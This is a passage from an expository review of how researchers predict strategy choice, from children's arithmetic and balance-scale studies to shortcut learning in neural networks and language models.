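If d stays large for several trials, the feature begins to affect the strategy's strength. Siegler applied the model to problems such as 18 + 7 − 7, where a child can skip the arithmetic and say "18". Suppose the simulation has used this shortcut on 40 problems. The shortcut did unusually well on 18 of the 20 in which the last two numbers were equal, and on 1 of the other 20, so d is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Half of the problems were in red type, and the shortcut did unusually well on 10 of those and 9 of the rest, so d for colour is only 0.05. SCADS\* would use the equality of the numbers and ignore the colour.

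This works because colour and equality varied separately. If all the problems with two equal numbers, and only those, had been in red type, d would have been 0.85 for both features, and we would have had the same difficulty as with the parcel sorter.

### Rival accounts and their tests

Other theories agree that experience drives strategy choice but differ about what people learn from it. In the simplest theories, people learn how well each strategy works on average. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto's 2006 model, SSL (strategy selection learning), and Ido Erev and Greg Barron's 2005 model, RELACS, are both of this type.

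Lovett and Anderson (1995), in *Making heads or tails out of selecting problem-solving strategies*, studied a puzzle that people could solve in two ways. They built their model in ACT-R, a general theory of cognition in the form of a program, and it predicted individual people's choices from their own successes and failures. In the version of ACT-R's rule that Lieder and Griffiths give, each strategy has the value

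P × G − C

where P is the estimated chance of success, G the worth of the goal and C the estimated cost. If the goal is worth 20, a strategy with a 90% chance and a cost of 5 has a value of 13, and one with a 60% chance and a cost of 1 has a value of 11. Lieder and Griffiths object that this kind of learning ignores similarity between problems, so success on one problem tells the model nothing specific about another like it.

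Their own theory puts the features of the problem at the centre. People learn to predict how well each strategy will do on a problem x and how long it will take, and they choose by the difference:

V(s, x) = expected reward − γ × expected time

Here s is the strategy and γ is the value of a unit of time. The model computes its predictions from weighted sums of the problem's features and learns the weights from experience. To choose a strategy, it draws the weights at random from the range that is still plausible given its experience, so it sometimes tries a strategy whose performance is uncertain.

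Suppose counting from one takes 1 second per count, counting up from the larger number takes 2.2 seconds per count, and both always give the right answer. The predicted times are 10 and 2.2 seconds for 9 + 1, and 10 and 11 seconds for 5 + 5. In both cases, the faster strategy is the one children tend to use. For 30 + 2, a larger sum than any the child has seen, the predicted times are 32 and 4.4 seconds. A feature record like ASCM's would treat 30 + 2 like any other problem with a large difference between the two numbers. The weighted sum extrapolates to the larger problem, which helps only if the times keep growing in the same way.

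Lieder and Griffiths tested this with two methods of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick on short or nearly sorted lists, but on long reversed lists its time grows with the square of the length. Merge sort takes about the same time whatever the order. One hundred people practised both methods on 11 lists of at most 32 numbers, then chose a method for new lists, many of which had 49 to 64 numbers. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so anyone who relied on average speed would have used it for the long reversed lists too.

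Participants chose merge sort for 82% of the long reversed lists, where it was better. They chose it for only 30% of the long, nearly sorted lists and 27% of the short ones, where it was worse. 83% of participants chose merge sort more often where it was better than where it was worse. Lieder and Griffiths' model did so in 70.5% of simulations, and the best version of SCADS, which had categories tailored to the experiment, did so in 59%. No version of SSL or RELACS predicted the pattern. The experiment is close to the test someone would want for predicting a network's strategy, because the new lists lay outside the range of the practice lists. However, Lieder and Griffiths built the rival simulations themselves, and their own model still underestimated how well people chose.

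The averaging account, SSL, did better on Rieskamp and Otto's data. Their participants made 168 choices between investments. Depending on the condition, the best strategy throughout was either a quick rule that used only the most informative difference or a fuller weighing of the evidence. Rieskamp and Otto used the conflict inputs among these choices to see which strategy people were following, and found that people gradually moved towards the better one for their condition. When Lieder and Griffiths fitted both models to these data, SSL had less than half the squared error of their own model (0.0018 against 0.0043).

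The two results are compatible. When one strategy is best on every problem, a problem's features don't improve predictions, and a running average describes people well. In simulations where half of the problems favoured each strategy, models that learned only averages fell to chance, while Lieder and Griffiths' model was right more than 60% of the time. A model can therefore predict people's choices well when one strategy is always best without capturing how they choose, and testing it on problems that favour different strategies can reveal this.

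### Whether the strategies are correctly identified

These findings rely on children's reports of which strategy they used, and children might misremember or say what an adult wants to hear. Siegler's solution times are good evidence against widespread error in the reports, since the times fitted the counting-up model only when children said they had counted up. Siegler also cites evidence that children as young as five give valid reports if asked right after the problem.

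Children's reports of their strategies can be wrong when a strategy is new. In an experiment by Siegler and Elsbeth Stern, most children began to use the shortcut on problems like 18 + 7 − 7 while still saying that they had added and subtracted, though they answered too fast to have done so. SCADS\* explains this mismatch by allowing a strategy to be reported only when its number of uses multiplied by its average time exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 10, a 12-second calculation can be reported from its first use, but a 2-second shortcut only from its sixth. On this account, self-reports are least reliable for strategies that are both fast and new.

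Records of speed and accuracy can mislead even when the reports are right, because children don't assign strategies to problems at random. Suppose counting up takes 3 seconds on easy problems and 12 on hard ones, while counting from one takes 4 and 10. A child who always picks the faster method will count up only on easy problems, taking 3 seconds, and count from one only on hard ones, taking 10, so counting up will look much faster. If the child used each method on an equal mix of easy and hard problems, counting up would average 7.5 seconds and counting from one would average 7.

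Siegler and Patrick Lemaire introduced the *choice/no-choice method* in 1997 to remove this bias. In one condition people choose freely, and in the others they must use a given strategy on every problem. Researchers use the forced conditions to measure how well each strategy works, and the free condition to see whether people choose the strategies that work better. *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use* reviews the first decade or so of such studies. The method requires researchers to list the strategies in advance and participants to be able to use any of them on request.

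The five patterns of behaviour that Siegler and Stern classed as separate strategies on the shortcut problems may come from only two mechanisms, calculation and the shortcut. The SCADS\* model produces all five patterns from these two. If the shortcut interrupts the calculation late, the child appears to use an intermediate method, and earlier interruptions produce the other patterns. This looks less like pure gating than like competition, in which one strategy can take over while another is running.

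Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland (2014), in *Two Plus Three Is Five*, suggest that many so-called strategies consist of smaller elements that people assemble as they work. Their simulation chooses one action at a time, such as putting up fingers for one of the numbers or saying the next number in the count. It started with the finger-counting method that the children had learned and a slight tendency to continue counting. It then developed the same new strategies as the children, with similar errors, without a list of strategies to choose from. They tested it only on sums up to 5, and the children's detailed data were unavailable for comparison. If they are right, an unfamiliar problem could bring out a combination of steps that the child has never used, and a model that chooses from a fixed list of strategies would give that combination zero probability.

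Researchers even disagree about whether people come to retrieve answers from memory. *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval* examines adults who learn sums such as C + 3 = F. Larger additions still took longer after practice, and the paper concludes that people had learned to count faster rather than switched to memory. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) includes both counting and retrieval, chooses between them by expected duration, and finds that both persist at the end of learning. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, still describe the debate as heated.

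The two explanations may fit practised problems equally well but predict different results on new ones. Suppose a person has practised A + 5 and now sees C + 2 for the first time. If they memorised answers, they have none stored for C + 2 and must count slowly, but if they became quick at moving from C to D to E, they should answer fast.

### From children to networks

Researchers could apply the same basic procedure to a network by recording which strategy it uses on many inputs, fitting the probability of each strategy to features of those inputs, and testing the fitted model on feature values or combinations absent from the fitting data. They could identify the network's strategy using conflict inputs, on which the strategies give different answers, instead of self-reports. Ablation can roughly approximate the no-choice condition by showing how well one strategy works when another is switched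 off.

Other parts of Siegler's models may not transfer to neural networks. His models contain a separate process that chooses a strategy and then runs it, whereas the heuristics in Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic circuit all contribute to the same answer at once. A network could still contain a process that chooses. Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit that settled which Othello rules applied, and Lieder and Griffiths note that a simple feed-forward network could carry out their selection rule. Children save effort by avoiding slow strategies, but a network that answers in one pass does the same amount of computation whichever strategy prevails. Differences in effort could matter more in a language model that writes out its reasoning, where one method may take far more text than another. Finally, a child's records change with every problem, while a network's weights stay fixed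 after training.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have fitted ASCM, SCADS or SCADS\* to the choices of a trained language model. The network most similar to Siegler's models is Rahman and Shrager's small one for adding the numbers 1 to 5. It recalls a sum if its confidence is high enough and otherwise counts on fingers, using counting skills it has learned. Its use of finger-counting rises during training, then falls to zero as recall improves. Rahman and Shrager built the two strategies and the threshold into the design, and left adaptive choice among several strategies for later work. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) restates Lieder and Griffiths' theory as part of a formal framework for language-model reasoning.

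*On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) estimates the shares of reasoning, memorisation and guessing in language models' answers from changes in accuracy when the correct option moves to a different position. These shares do not show which strategy a model used on a particular question. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compares language models' repeated choices with three fixed strategies. The strategy of following the most recent outcomes matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices on average, but no model followed any of the three consistently.

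*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) comes closer to a real forecast. Its cognitive model has parameters for factors such as memory and a tendency to repeat choices. In all 38 comparisons, the model predicted held-out choices better than each agent's own choice frequencies did. This does not establish that it would predict choices in a new kind of game.

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, fitted strategy choice directly to features of the problem. They gave four DeepSeek and Qwen models a table of trials and asked which two variables determined the outcome. A model can test one pair of variables at a time, or go through the trials and eliminate pairs that don't fit. With 4 variables there are 6 pairs, and with 16 there are 120. Another language model read the reasoning and classified the strategy, agreeing with human labels on 86% of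 a sample of 100. This is a form of self-report, and the written steps may not show how the model reached its answer.

Elimination became more common as the number of pairs grew, and slightly less common with more trials. The fitted coefficients imply that, around the average problem, doubling the number of pairs roughly doubles the odds of elimination (if the logarithms are natural ones), while each extra trial lowers the odds by about 14%. The fit was modest, with a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 0 means the features don't improve the prediction. Hu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a rational response to the amount of computation required, but a model could also have learned it from worked solutions in its training data.

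They did not test the regression on held-out kinds of problem, and their data suggest where it would fail. The regression includes the numbers of pairs and trials but not the logical rule linking the variables to the outcome. When that rule was "exactly one of the two is true" or its opposite, a single trial usually ruled out fewer pairs, and the Qwen models almost never used elimination, however many variables there were. A forecast based only on problem size would have wrongly predicted that these models would switch to elimination.

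## Tests on inputs where the strategies disagree

Hu and colleagues needed another language model to identify the strategy in each chain of reasoning. Experimenters can avoid this step by using conflict inputs, on which the strategies give different answers. Siegler used such inputs in 1976 in a children's task called the balance scale, and machine-learning researchers now test networks the same way.

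### The balance scale

A child sees a beam with evenly spaced pegs on either side of its pivot. The experimenter puts weights on one peg on each side, holds the beam still, and asks which side will go down or whether the beam will balance. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products.

*Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991) describes the four rules that Siegler thought people might use. Under Rule 1, a child compares only the weights. Under Rule 2, the child also compares the distances, but only when the weights are equal. Under Rule 3, the child always considers both weight and distance, and has to guess when they favour opposite sides. Under Rule 4, the child multiplies weight by distance on each side and compares the results.

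Suppose there are three weights on the first peg on the left and two weights on the fourth peg on the right. The products are 3 and 8, so the right side goes down. A child using Rule 1 will say "left", because three weights are more than two, and a child using Rule 4 will say "right". A single answer could be a slip or a lucky guess, so Siegler's later test had 24 problems, four of each of six types. Each rule has its own pattern of correct answers:

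| Problem type | What differs between the sides | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weight | Weight | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance | Distance | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict-weight | Both, and the heavier side goes down | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict-distance | Both, and the side with the greater distance goes down | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
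| Conflict-balance | Both, and the beam balances | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

In Siegler's problem names, "conflict" means that weight and distance favour opposite sides. A distance problem has no such conflict, but it is still a conflict input for Rules 1 and 2 because they give different answers to it. Surprisingly, the table also implies that a child who advances from Rule 2 to Rule 3 should get worse at conflict-weight problems.

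Siegler counted a child as using a rule if at least 21 of the child's 24 answers matched it. In his 1981 study, about 90% of the children fitted one of the four rules. Guessing can't explain this, since choosing at random among the three answers would match Rule 1 that closely about once in 16 million tests. But a different systematic procedure could produce the same patterns of answers.

### Rule-like answers from gradual learning

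McClelland and Jenkins showed that a small network could do so. It had separate middle units for weight and for distance, and two output units, one for each side of the beam. If one output exceeded the other by more than 0.333, they counted that side as the network's answer. Otherwise they counted the answer as "balance". They made problems with equal distances five or ten times as common in training as other problems, because they assumed that children have more experience with weight.

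After each round of training, the network took a 24-problem test based on Siegler's. After an initial period, its answers fitted one of the four rules in 85% of tests. It generally moved from Rule 1 to Rule 2 and then to Rule 3, and sometimes reached Rule 4. Yet the network contained none of these rules; training had only strengthened its connections, first those for weight and later those for distance.

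A simple score shows how gradual change can look like a sequence of rules:

score = weight difference + b × distance difference

Both differences are left minus right, and the answer is "balance" if the score lies between −0.5 and 0.5. As b grows, the answers change as follows:

| b | Equal weights, left three pegs further out | Left two weights heavier, right three pegs further out | Resembles |
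|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 (balance) | 1.7 (left) | Rule 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 (left) | 1.1 (left) | Rule 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 (left) | −0.7 (right) | Rule 3 or 4 |

The two accounts predict different answers to more extreme problems. Suppose the left side has one extra weight and the right side's weights are four pegs further out. Someone who really uses Rule 2 will say "left". Under the other account, with b at 0.3, the score is −0.2, so the answer is "balance".

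McClelland and Jenkins cite a study that gave extra conflict problems to children classed under Rule 3 and found that they were trading weight against distance rather than guessing. In its Rule 3 phase, the network got more conflict-balance problems right than children do. Its rule-like progress also depended on both the uneven training data and the separate units for weight and distance.

*Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997) argues that Siegler's cut-off for assigning children to rules is arbitrary. It recommends a statistical method that estimates from the answers how many rules people use and what those rules are. In *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (2015), Hofman, Visser and colleagues compared a rule-based model of this kind with a weighted sum and a hybrid of the two. The rule-based model best fitted the answers from 779 paper tests,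 while the hybrid best fitted those of 808 people who worked online with feedback, time pressure and rewards. These were different groups of people, but the result suggests that a strategy identified under one set of conditions may not be the one used under another.

### Predictivity and availability

In 2019, R. Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published HANS, a set of conflict inputs for language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) summarises the results for BERT, an early language model. In BERT's training data for this task, 90% of the examples with high word overlap had the label "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. BERT accordingly inferred "the judge followed the lawyer" from "the lawyer followed the judge", and consistently failed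 on such pairs. It relied on word overlap even though probes could read who did what to whom from its activations with more than 90% accuracy.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain such cases by separating two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the correct label in the training data, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They call the more available but less predictive feature the shortcut and the other the core feature.

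To vary predictivity and availability independently, they built artificial data from two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core. Each number's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, which is +1 or −1. They multiplied each number by a scaling factor and then by its own random direction, a list of 100 numbers, and added the two resulting lists to make the input. A larger factor makes a feature more available without making it more predictive, as if the depot's camera recorded colour on a larger scale.

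After training, each network classified 900 probes that evenly covered the combinations of z_s and z_c. With the network's answer ŷ written as +1 or −1, its reliance on the shortcut is

reliance = |mean of ŷ × sign(z_s)| − |mean of ŷ × sign(z_c)|

If the network is right whenever the shortcut and core features agree, its reliance on the shortcut equals the share of conflict probes on which it follows the shortcut minus the share on which it follows the core feature. A network that follows the shortcut on 75% of conflict probes and the core feature on the other 25% has a reliance of 0.5.

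Some reliance on a shortcut is justified, because a less predictive feature can still carry information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with an ideal statistical classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier

In one setting, the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9, the shortcut feature has 0.85, and their correlation within each class is 0.6. The standard formula for the ideal classifier then gives a unit of the core about 2.5 times the weight of a unit of the shortcut. Scaling doesn't change the ideal classifier's decisions, because if the shortcut's values become 64 times larger, the classifier divides their weight by 64. Any shortcut bias is therefore reliance on the shortcut that predictivity cannot explain.

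When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers. It was small in linear networks, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. In a test with images, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square. ResNet-18, a standard image network, was biased towards the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive.

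Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for how the two properties trade off in very wide networks with two layers. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the scaling factor and μ is the distance of the feature's class average from zero, which grows with predictivity. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 to 1.04. By this rule, the shortcut should dominate once its scaling factor is more than 1.24 times the core's. The derivation relies on several approximations and predicts which feature will dominate, not how large the bias will be.

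### Birds and backgrounds

In artificial data, Hermann and colleagues set the availability themselves. To study more natural images, they used Waterbirds, which combines photographs of land or water birds with land or water backgrounds. ResNet-18 had to classify the bird. The researchers kept the predictivity of the bird type at 0.99 and varied the predictivity of the background.

An ideal classifier would hardly ever follow the background when it conflicts with the bird. Suppose the bird indicates the correct label 99% of the time and the background does so 90% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the odds favour the bird's label by 99 to 9, or 11 to 1.

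As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18's accuracy rose on pictures where the bird and background matched and fell on pictures where they didn't. Both changes were much larger than the ideal classifier's. Networks that sorted celebrity photographs by the label "attractive" also relied too much on whether the person was smiling.

Hermann and colleagues inferred that the background was more available than the bird. On its own, this inference is circular as a basis for forecasting, because it infers availability from the behaviour that availability is supposed to explain. They therefore changed the background's availability directly. They enlarged the bird, or altered the background by removing patches, taking out colour, blurring fine detail or adding noise. Networks trained on the altered pictures relied more on the bird when bird and background disagreed. The same changes affected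 a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, though pretraining reduced the reliance on the background.

### Measuring availability before training on the task

Lovering and colleagues tried to forecast reliance from a measurement made in advance. They asked how many bits it takes to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the network's representations of the sentences. If a classifier learns the feature quickly, it takes few bits. Their measure of relative extractability is

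bits for the unreliable feature ÷ bits for the reliable feature

so a higher value means that the reliable feature is comparatively easy to extract.

The first experiments used sequences of ten numbers, and the unreliable feature was the presence of the number 2. When the reliable feature was the presence of the number 1, relative extractability was about 1.26, and the network learned to ignore the 2 when only 0.1% of its training examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the reliable feature was that the first and last numbers matched, relative extractability was 0.001, and the network kept making mistakes even when a large share of the examples contradicted the unreliable feature.

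The main experiment used 20 pairs of features in English sentences. In one pair, the reliable feature was that the verb agreed with its subject, and the unreliable one was that the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples a model needed to perform almost perfectly. Models tended to need fewer counterexamples when the relative extractability was higher. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean the need for counterexamples always fell as extractability rose. When the reliable feature was easier to extract, models could adopt it without seeing any counterexamples.

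This forecasts what a training recipe will produce. It ranks feature pairs but doesn't predict the answer to any particular sentence. The paper acknowledges that the correlations don't show that extractability causes reliance. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the result to models that learn from rewards.

If a feature is easy to extract from a model after training on the task, that is poor evidence that the model relies on it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) cites the finding that an unreliable feature can be easier to extract from models trained on balanced data, where it does not predict the label. In the paper's own experiments, some unreliable features stayed easy to extract no matter how weakly they correlated with the label.

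### Conflict and suppression

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) added *suppression*, a test that removes or weakens one cue without making it contradict the other. They laid artificial textures over photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object during training. They then tested the networks on conflict images, images without the texture, and images in which texture had almost completely replaced the object.

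In one experiment, they trained only a simple classifier on the fixed outputs of existing image networks. These are the average results:

| Texture matches object in training | Ordinary test: correct | Conflict: follows object | Conflict: follows texture | No texture: correct | Object suppressed: follows texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% | 10.7% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% | 48.0% |
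| 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% | 83.7% |

The classifiers that rely most on texture score highest on the ordinary test. In the bottom row, their accuracy is 35.6% without the texture but 11.4% when the texture conflicts with the object. They had some ability to recognise objects, but the conflicting texture overrode it.

When Park and colleagues degraded the training images but kept the texture perfectly predictive, the classifiers still followed the texture on 77.3% of conflict images. One image network had almost the same ordinary accuracy in this condition (89.1%) as with a 50% texture match (89.4%), but its accuracy on conflict images was 3.7% in the first case and 72.5% in the second.

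Park and colleagues also trained whole networks in two stages. When the texture matched the object 10% of the time in the first stage, the networks followed the texture on 6.8% of conflict images at the end of that stage, compared with 74.7% when it matched 75% of the time. The networks then trained on data in which the texture was highly predictive. After one pass through these data, the 10% group followed the texture on 82.7% of conflict images. After 48 passes it did so on all of them, so a forecast based on the first stage alone would have been badly wrong.

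Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, turn conflict into a formal definition of a shortcut, using pairs of inputs. For the parcel sorter, take pairs that differ in colour but not shape, and pairs that differ in shape but not colour. For each kind of pair, calculate

S = share of pairs given the same answer − share of pairs with the same correct label

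Colour is a shortcut relative to shape if S is lower for pairs that differ in colour than for pairs that differ in shape. The bias is half the difference between the two values. A sorter that uses colour gives different answers to a red square parcel and a blue square one, which belong in the same chute, so S is −1. It gives the same answer to a red square parcel and a red round one, which belong in different chutes, so S is +1 and the bias is 1. For a sorter that uses shape, S is 0 for both pairs, so the bias is 0.

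The definition makes "shortcut" a relation between two features and a particular model, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which features count as simple. It is also so broad that, as Li and colleagues prove, a model with some right and some wrong answers always has a shortcut relative to the core feature. But their definition of a feature includes the model's own output, which satisfies the condition automatically. To predict a model's answers, a researcher still has to describe the shortcut without referring to those answers. The game theory, which treats training examples as players, concerns how training strengthens one feature over another.

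### One network, two ways of recalling

A conflict test can give different results for different parts of the same output. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on several interrupted sequences of points. Within a sequence, the same rotation or reflection takes each point to the next. Each segment starts with its sequence's label, so the label appears again when the sequence resumes.

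The network can continue a resumed sequence either by looking up the sequence that goes with the label or by working out from the latest point which sequence it is in. Only the first method can predict the first point after the label. From the second point onwards, both methods work, and they agree on ordinary data.

Daniels and colleagues made the strategies disagree by swapping in the label of another sequence. The error on the first point rose sharply, as expected if the network looks up the label. The errors on later points barely changed, so the network must have been using the points themselves. In another test, all the sequences passed through the same point just after the label, so the next point could be predicted only from the label. The network still failed to use the label for this second point, where its typical squared error was near 1, compared with about 0.01 in the ordinary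 test.

Daniels and colleagues then searched for the smallest circuits that could predict the first point and the second. Of the network's 32,936 connections, they kept 200 for the first point and 40 for the second, with none in common. Each circuit predicted the other point poorly. The search used only one arrangement of five sequences, so it is weaker evidence than the misdirection tests. They found a similar gap in timing in OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a translation task with arbitrary labels. The model learned to produce the second token of the answer well before it could reliably produce the first.

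Which strategy the network follows here depends on the position in the output. Given a wrong label, the network mostly recovers after one mistake, so someone who tested only the first point would wrongly predict that the label throws off the whole continuation.

### Where conflict tests can mislead

A conflict test needs a list of candidate strategies, and the list may be incomplete. *The Balance-Scale Dilemma* (Normandeau, Larivée and colleagues, 1989) examined this criticism of Siegler's method, which can detect only the four rules on its list. Some networks also turned out to use a heuristic that no one had listed, relying on the first symbol of a sequence. The list is harder to write when the candidates are goals instead of visible cues.

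An unlisted strategy can go unnoticed in a test with two possible answers, because every answer agrees with one of the candidate strategies. Latent class analysis helps because it estimates the rules from the answers. Offering more than two possible answers also helps. In Park and colleagues' experiment with ten kinds of object, the classifiers trained at a 10% match followed neither the object nor the texture on 38% of conflict images. At a 100% match the figure was 3%, so object and texture accounted for nearly all the answers.

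Conflict inputs may also be unusual in ways unrelated to the conflict. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, and found that image networks mostly followed texture while people followed shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that texture had an advantage because it also covered the background, and that it carried colours and fragments of shape with it. They suppressed cues instead of putting them in conflict. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

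Shuffled images are odd too, and suppressing a cue shows how well a network manages without it, whereas a conflict shows which cue it follows. The two measures can differ widely. In Park and colleagues' experiments, raising the texture match from 10% to 75% hardly changed accuracy on images without the texture (65.9% and 62.7%), but the classifiers followed the texture six times as often in conflicts.

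A better safeguard is to build several kinds of conflict, base the forecast on some of them and check it on the rest. When Daniels and colleagues used a label that belonged to none of the earlier sequences, the fully trained network partly treated the continuation as a new sequence, and its errors on later points rose. Someone who had seen only the results with swapped labels would have predicted that labels have no effect after the first point.

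Finally, a result at one cue strength may not hold at another, as with the duller and more vivid red parcels. Park and colleagues repeated their test with fainter and stronger textures. These are the results for classifiers trained at a 75% match:

| Strength of texture | Follows object | Follows texture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 62.1% | 18.9% |
| 0.25 | 51.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.35 | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.50 | 38.3% | 34.3% |

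The networks followed the object more than three times as often as the texture when the texture was faintest, and the two almost equally often when it was strongest. Graded tests like this one let a forecaster estimate the texture strength above which networks will mostly follow the texture, here probably a little above 0.50. That estimate assumes the trend continues beyond the tested range. It is also an average over seven image representations and three seeds, so an individual network may switch at a different strength.

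## Watching strategies change during learning

A conflict test shows which strategy a learner follows at the time of the test, but the learner may have followed another a week earlier and may go back to it. In Park and colleagues' two-stage experiment, networks that rarely followed texture after the first stage of training always followed it by the end of the second. Psychologists have a method for recording such changes as they happen, and machine-learning researchers can do much the same by saving copies of a network while it trains.

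### The microgenetic method

*The microgenetic method* (1991) requires researchers to observe each child throughout the period of change, observe often relative to the speed of the change, and analyse the record trial by trial to infer what caused the change. Weekly tests are frequent enough to follow a change that takes a year, but not one that takes an afternoon.

Flynn, Pine and Lewis (2006), in a later article also titled *The microgenetic method*, list five questions that researchers can answer with such a record. The first three concern the path of change (whether the learner moves to a different kind of strategy or uses the old one better), its rate (how suddenly it happens) and its breadth (how far it extends to other tasks). The other two concern variability, both between learners and in one learner's behaviour on similar tasks, and the source of the change, or what causes it. Breadth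 is the closest to forecasting, because it concerns what a learner will do with a new strategy on unfamiliar problems.

Occasional tests can make a sudden change of strategy look gradual. Researchers used to think that children gradually learn to sort pictures into categories to memorise them. Flynn and colleagues cite a study that tested children aged 8 to 12 nine times in 11 weeks and found that they jumped from random arrangements to nearly perfect sorting. Averaging across children can also hide such jumps. If ten children go from 0% to 100%, one each week, their average rises by 10 points a week even though no child improves gradually.

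Individual learners can also change strategies in a less orderly way than an average suggests. De Bordes, Boom and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model*, asked 66 children which way the last gear in a chain would turn. Their methods ranged from tracing each gear's motion in turn to checking whether the number of gears was odd or even. The methods had a clear developmental order, but individual children sometimes moved backwards or skipped a step. *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012) tested 98 children weekly for eight weeks and confirmed statistically that their strategies rose and fell in overlapping waves.

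### Two discoveries, trial by trial

Siegler and Eric Jenkins used the method to watch children discover that they could add by counting up from the larger number. They chose four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing this strategy and gave them seven addition problems a day for about 30 sessions. They filmed the children and asked after each problem how they had solved it. Siegler reports that seven of the nine children discovered the strategy, some in the first five sessions and others only after the 25th. Some children realised that they had found a better method, while others said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number.

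The most striking change came when the experimenters introduced problems such as 24 + 3, which takes 27 counts when starting from one but only three when counting up from the larger number. Within two sessions, counting up rose from 15% to 65% of the trials on which children counted. It remained common when more ordinary problems such as 7 + 4 replaced the hard ones. A forecaster who had seen only the children's earlier record on ordinary problems would have expected them to keep counting from one.

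*Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries* (Siegler and Stern, 1998) examines how children discover the shortcut for inversion problems, such as 18 + 7 − 7. The researchers tested 39 German second graders, set aside the eight who already used the shortcut, and randomly assigned the other 31 to two groups. Both groups solved 20 problems in each of eight weekly sessions. In four sessions, the *blocked* group received only inversion problems, while the *mixed* group received ten inversion problems and ten such as 18 + 7 − 5, on which the shortcut fails. In three other sessions, both groups received the same half-and-half mix, and the last session contained new types of problem.

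The researchers counted a trial as use of the shortcut if the child answered within 4 seconds, showed no sign of calculating and reported no calculation. They counted it as unconscious use if the child was equally fast but claimed to have added and subtracted. Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they reported using it. The change was abrupt, with children taking 12 seconds on average on the three trials before their first unconscious use and less than 3 seconds on that trial.

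Unconscious use of the shortcut was a good sign that conscious use would soon follow. In the blocked group, over the three trials just before each child first reported the shortcut, unconscious use occurred 80% of the time, compared with 9% of trials in the whole experiment. Flynn and colleagues describe a similar sign in a study of balance problems. Children whose hand gestures referred to one element of the problem while they talked about another were more likely to improve later, although they started no better than the rest.

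Children in the blocked group kept using the shortcut for the rest of the session in which they first reported it, but many relapsed the following week. On each of the first four problems that week, fewer than 35% used the shortcut, though more than 90% were using it again by the end of the session. SCADS\* reproduces this relapse as forgetting. Someone who had tested the children only at the end of the first session would have wrongly predicted how most of them would solve the first problems a week later.

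### Practice that predicted misuse

The eighth session tested how broadly each group applied the shortcut. It included two forms of problem that neither group had practised. On problems of the form A − B + B, such as 18 − 7 + 7, the shortcut still gives the right answer. On problems of the form A + B + B, such as 18 + 7 + 7, it gives 18 instead of 32, so these are conflict inputs for calculation and the shortcut.

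The blocked group used the shortcut more often than the mixed group on both kinds of new problem, so its extra practice with the shortcut helped on some and caused errors on others. Siegler and Stern had predicted more transfer in the blocked group because they thought that repeated use makes a strategy more active and so more likely to be used again. They based this prediction about unfamiliar problems on the mix of practice problems, and it concerned groups rather than individual children.

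The mix may have worked by teaching children how much to check. In a blocked session, a child could say the first number without looking at the other two and always be right. That habit would have failed on half the problems in a mixed session, so a child using the shortcut had to check whether the last two numbers matched. Neither group could learn from practice that the signs mattered, because every problem had a plus followed by a minus.

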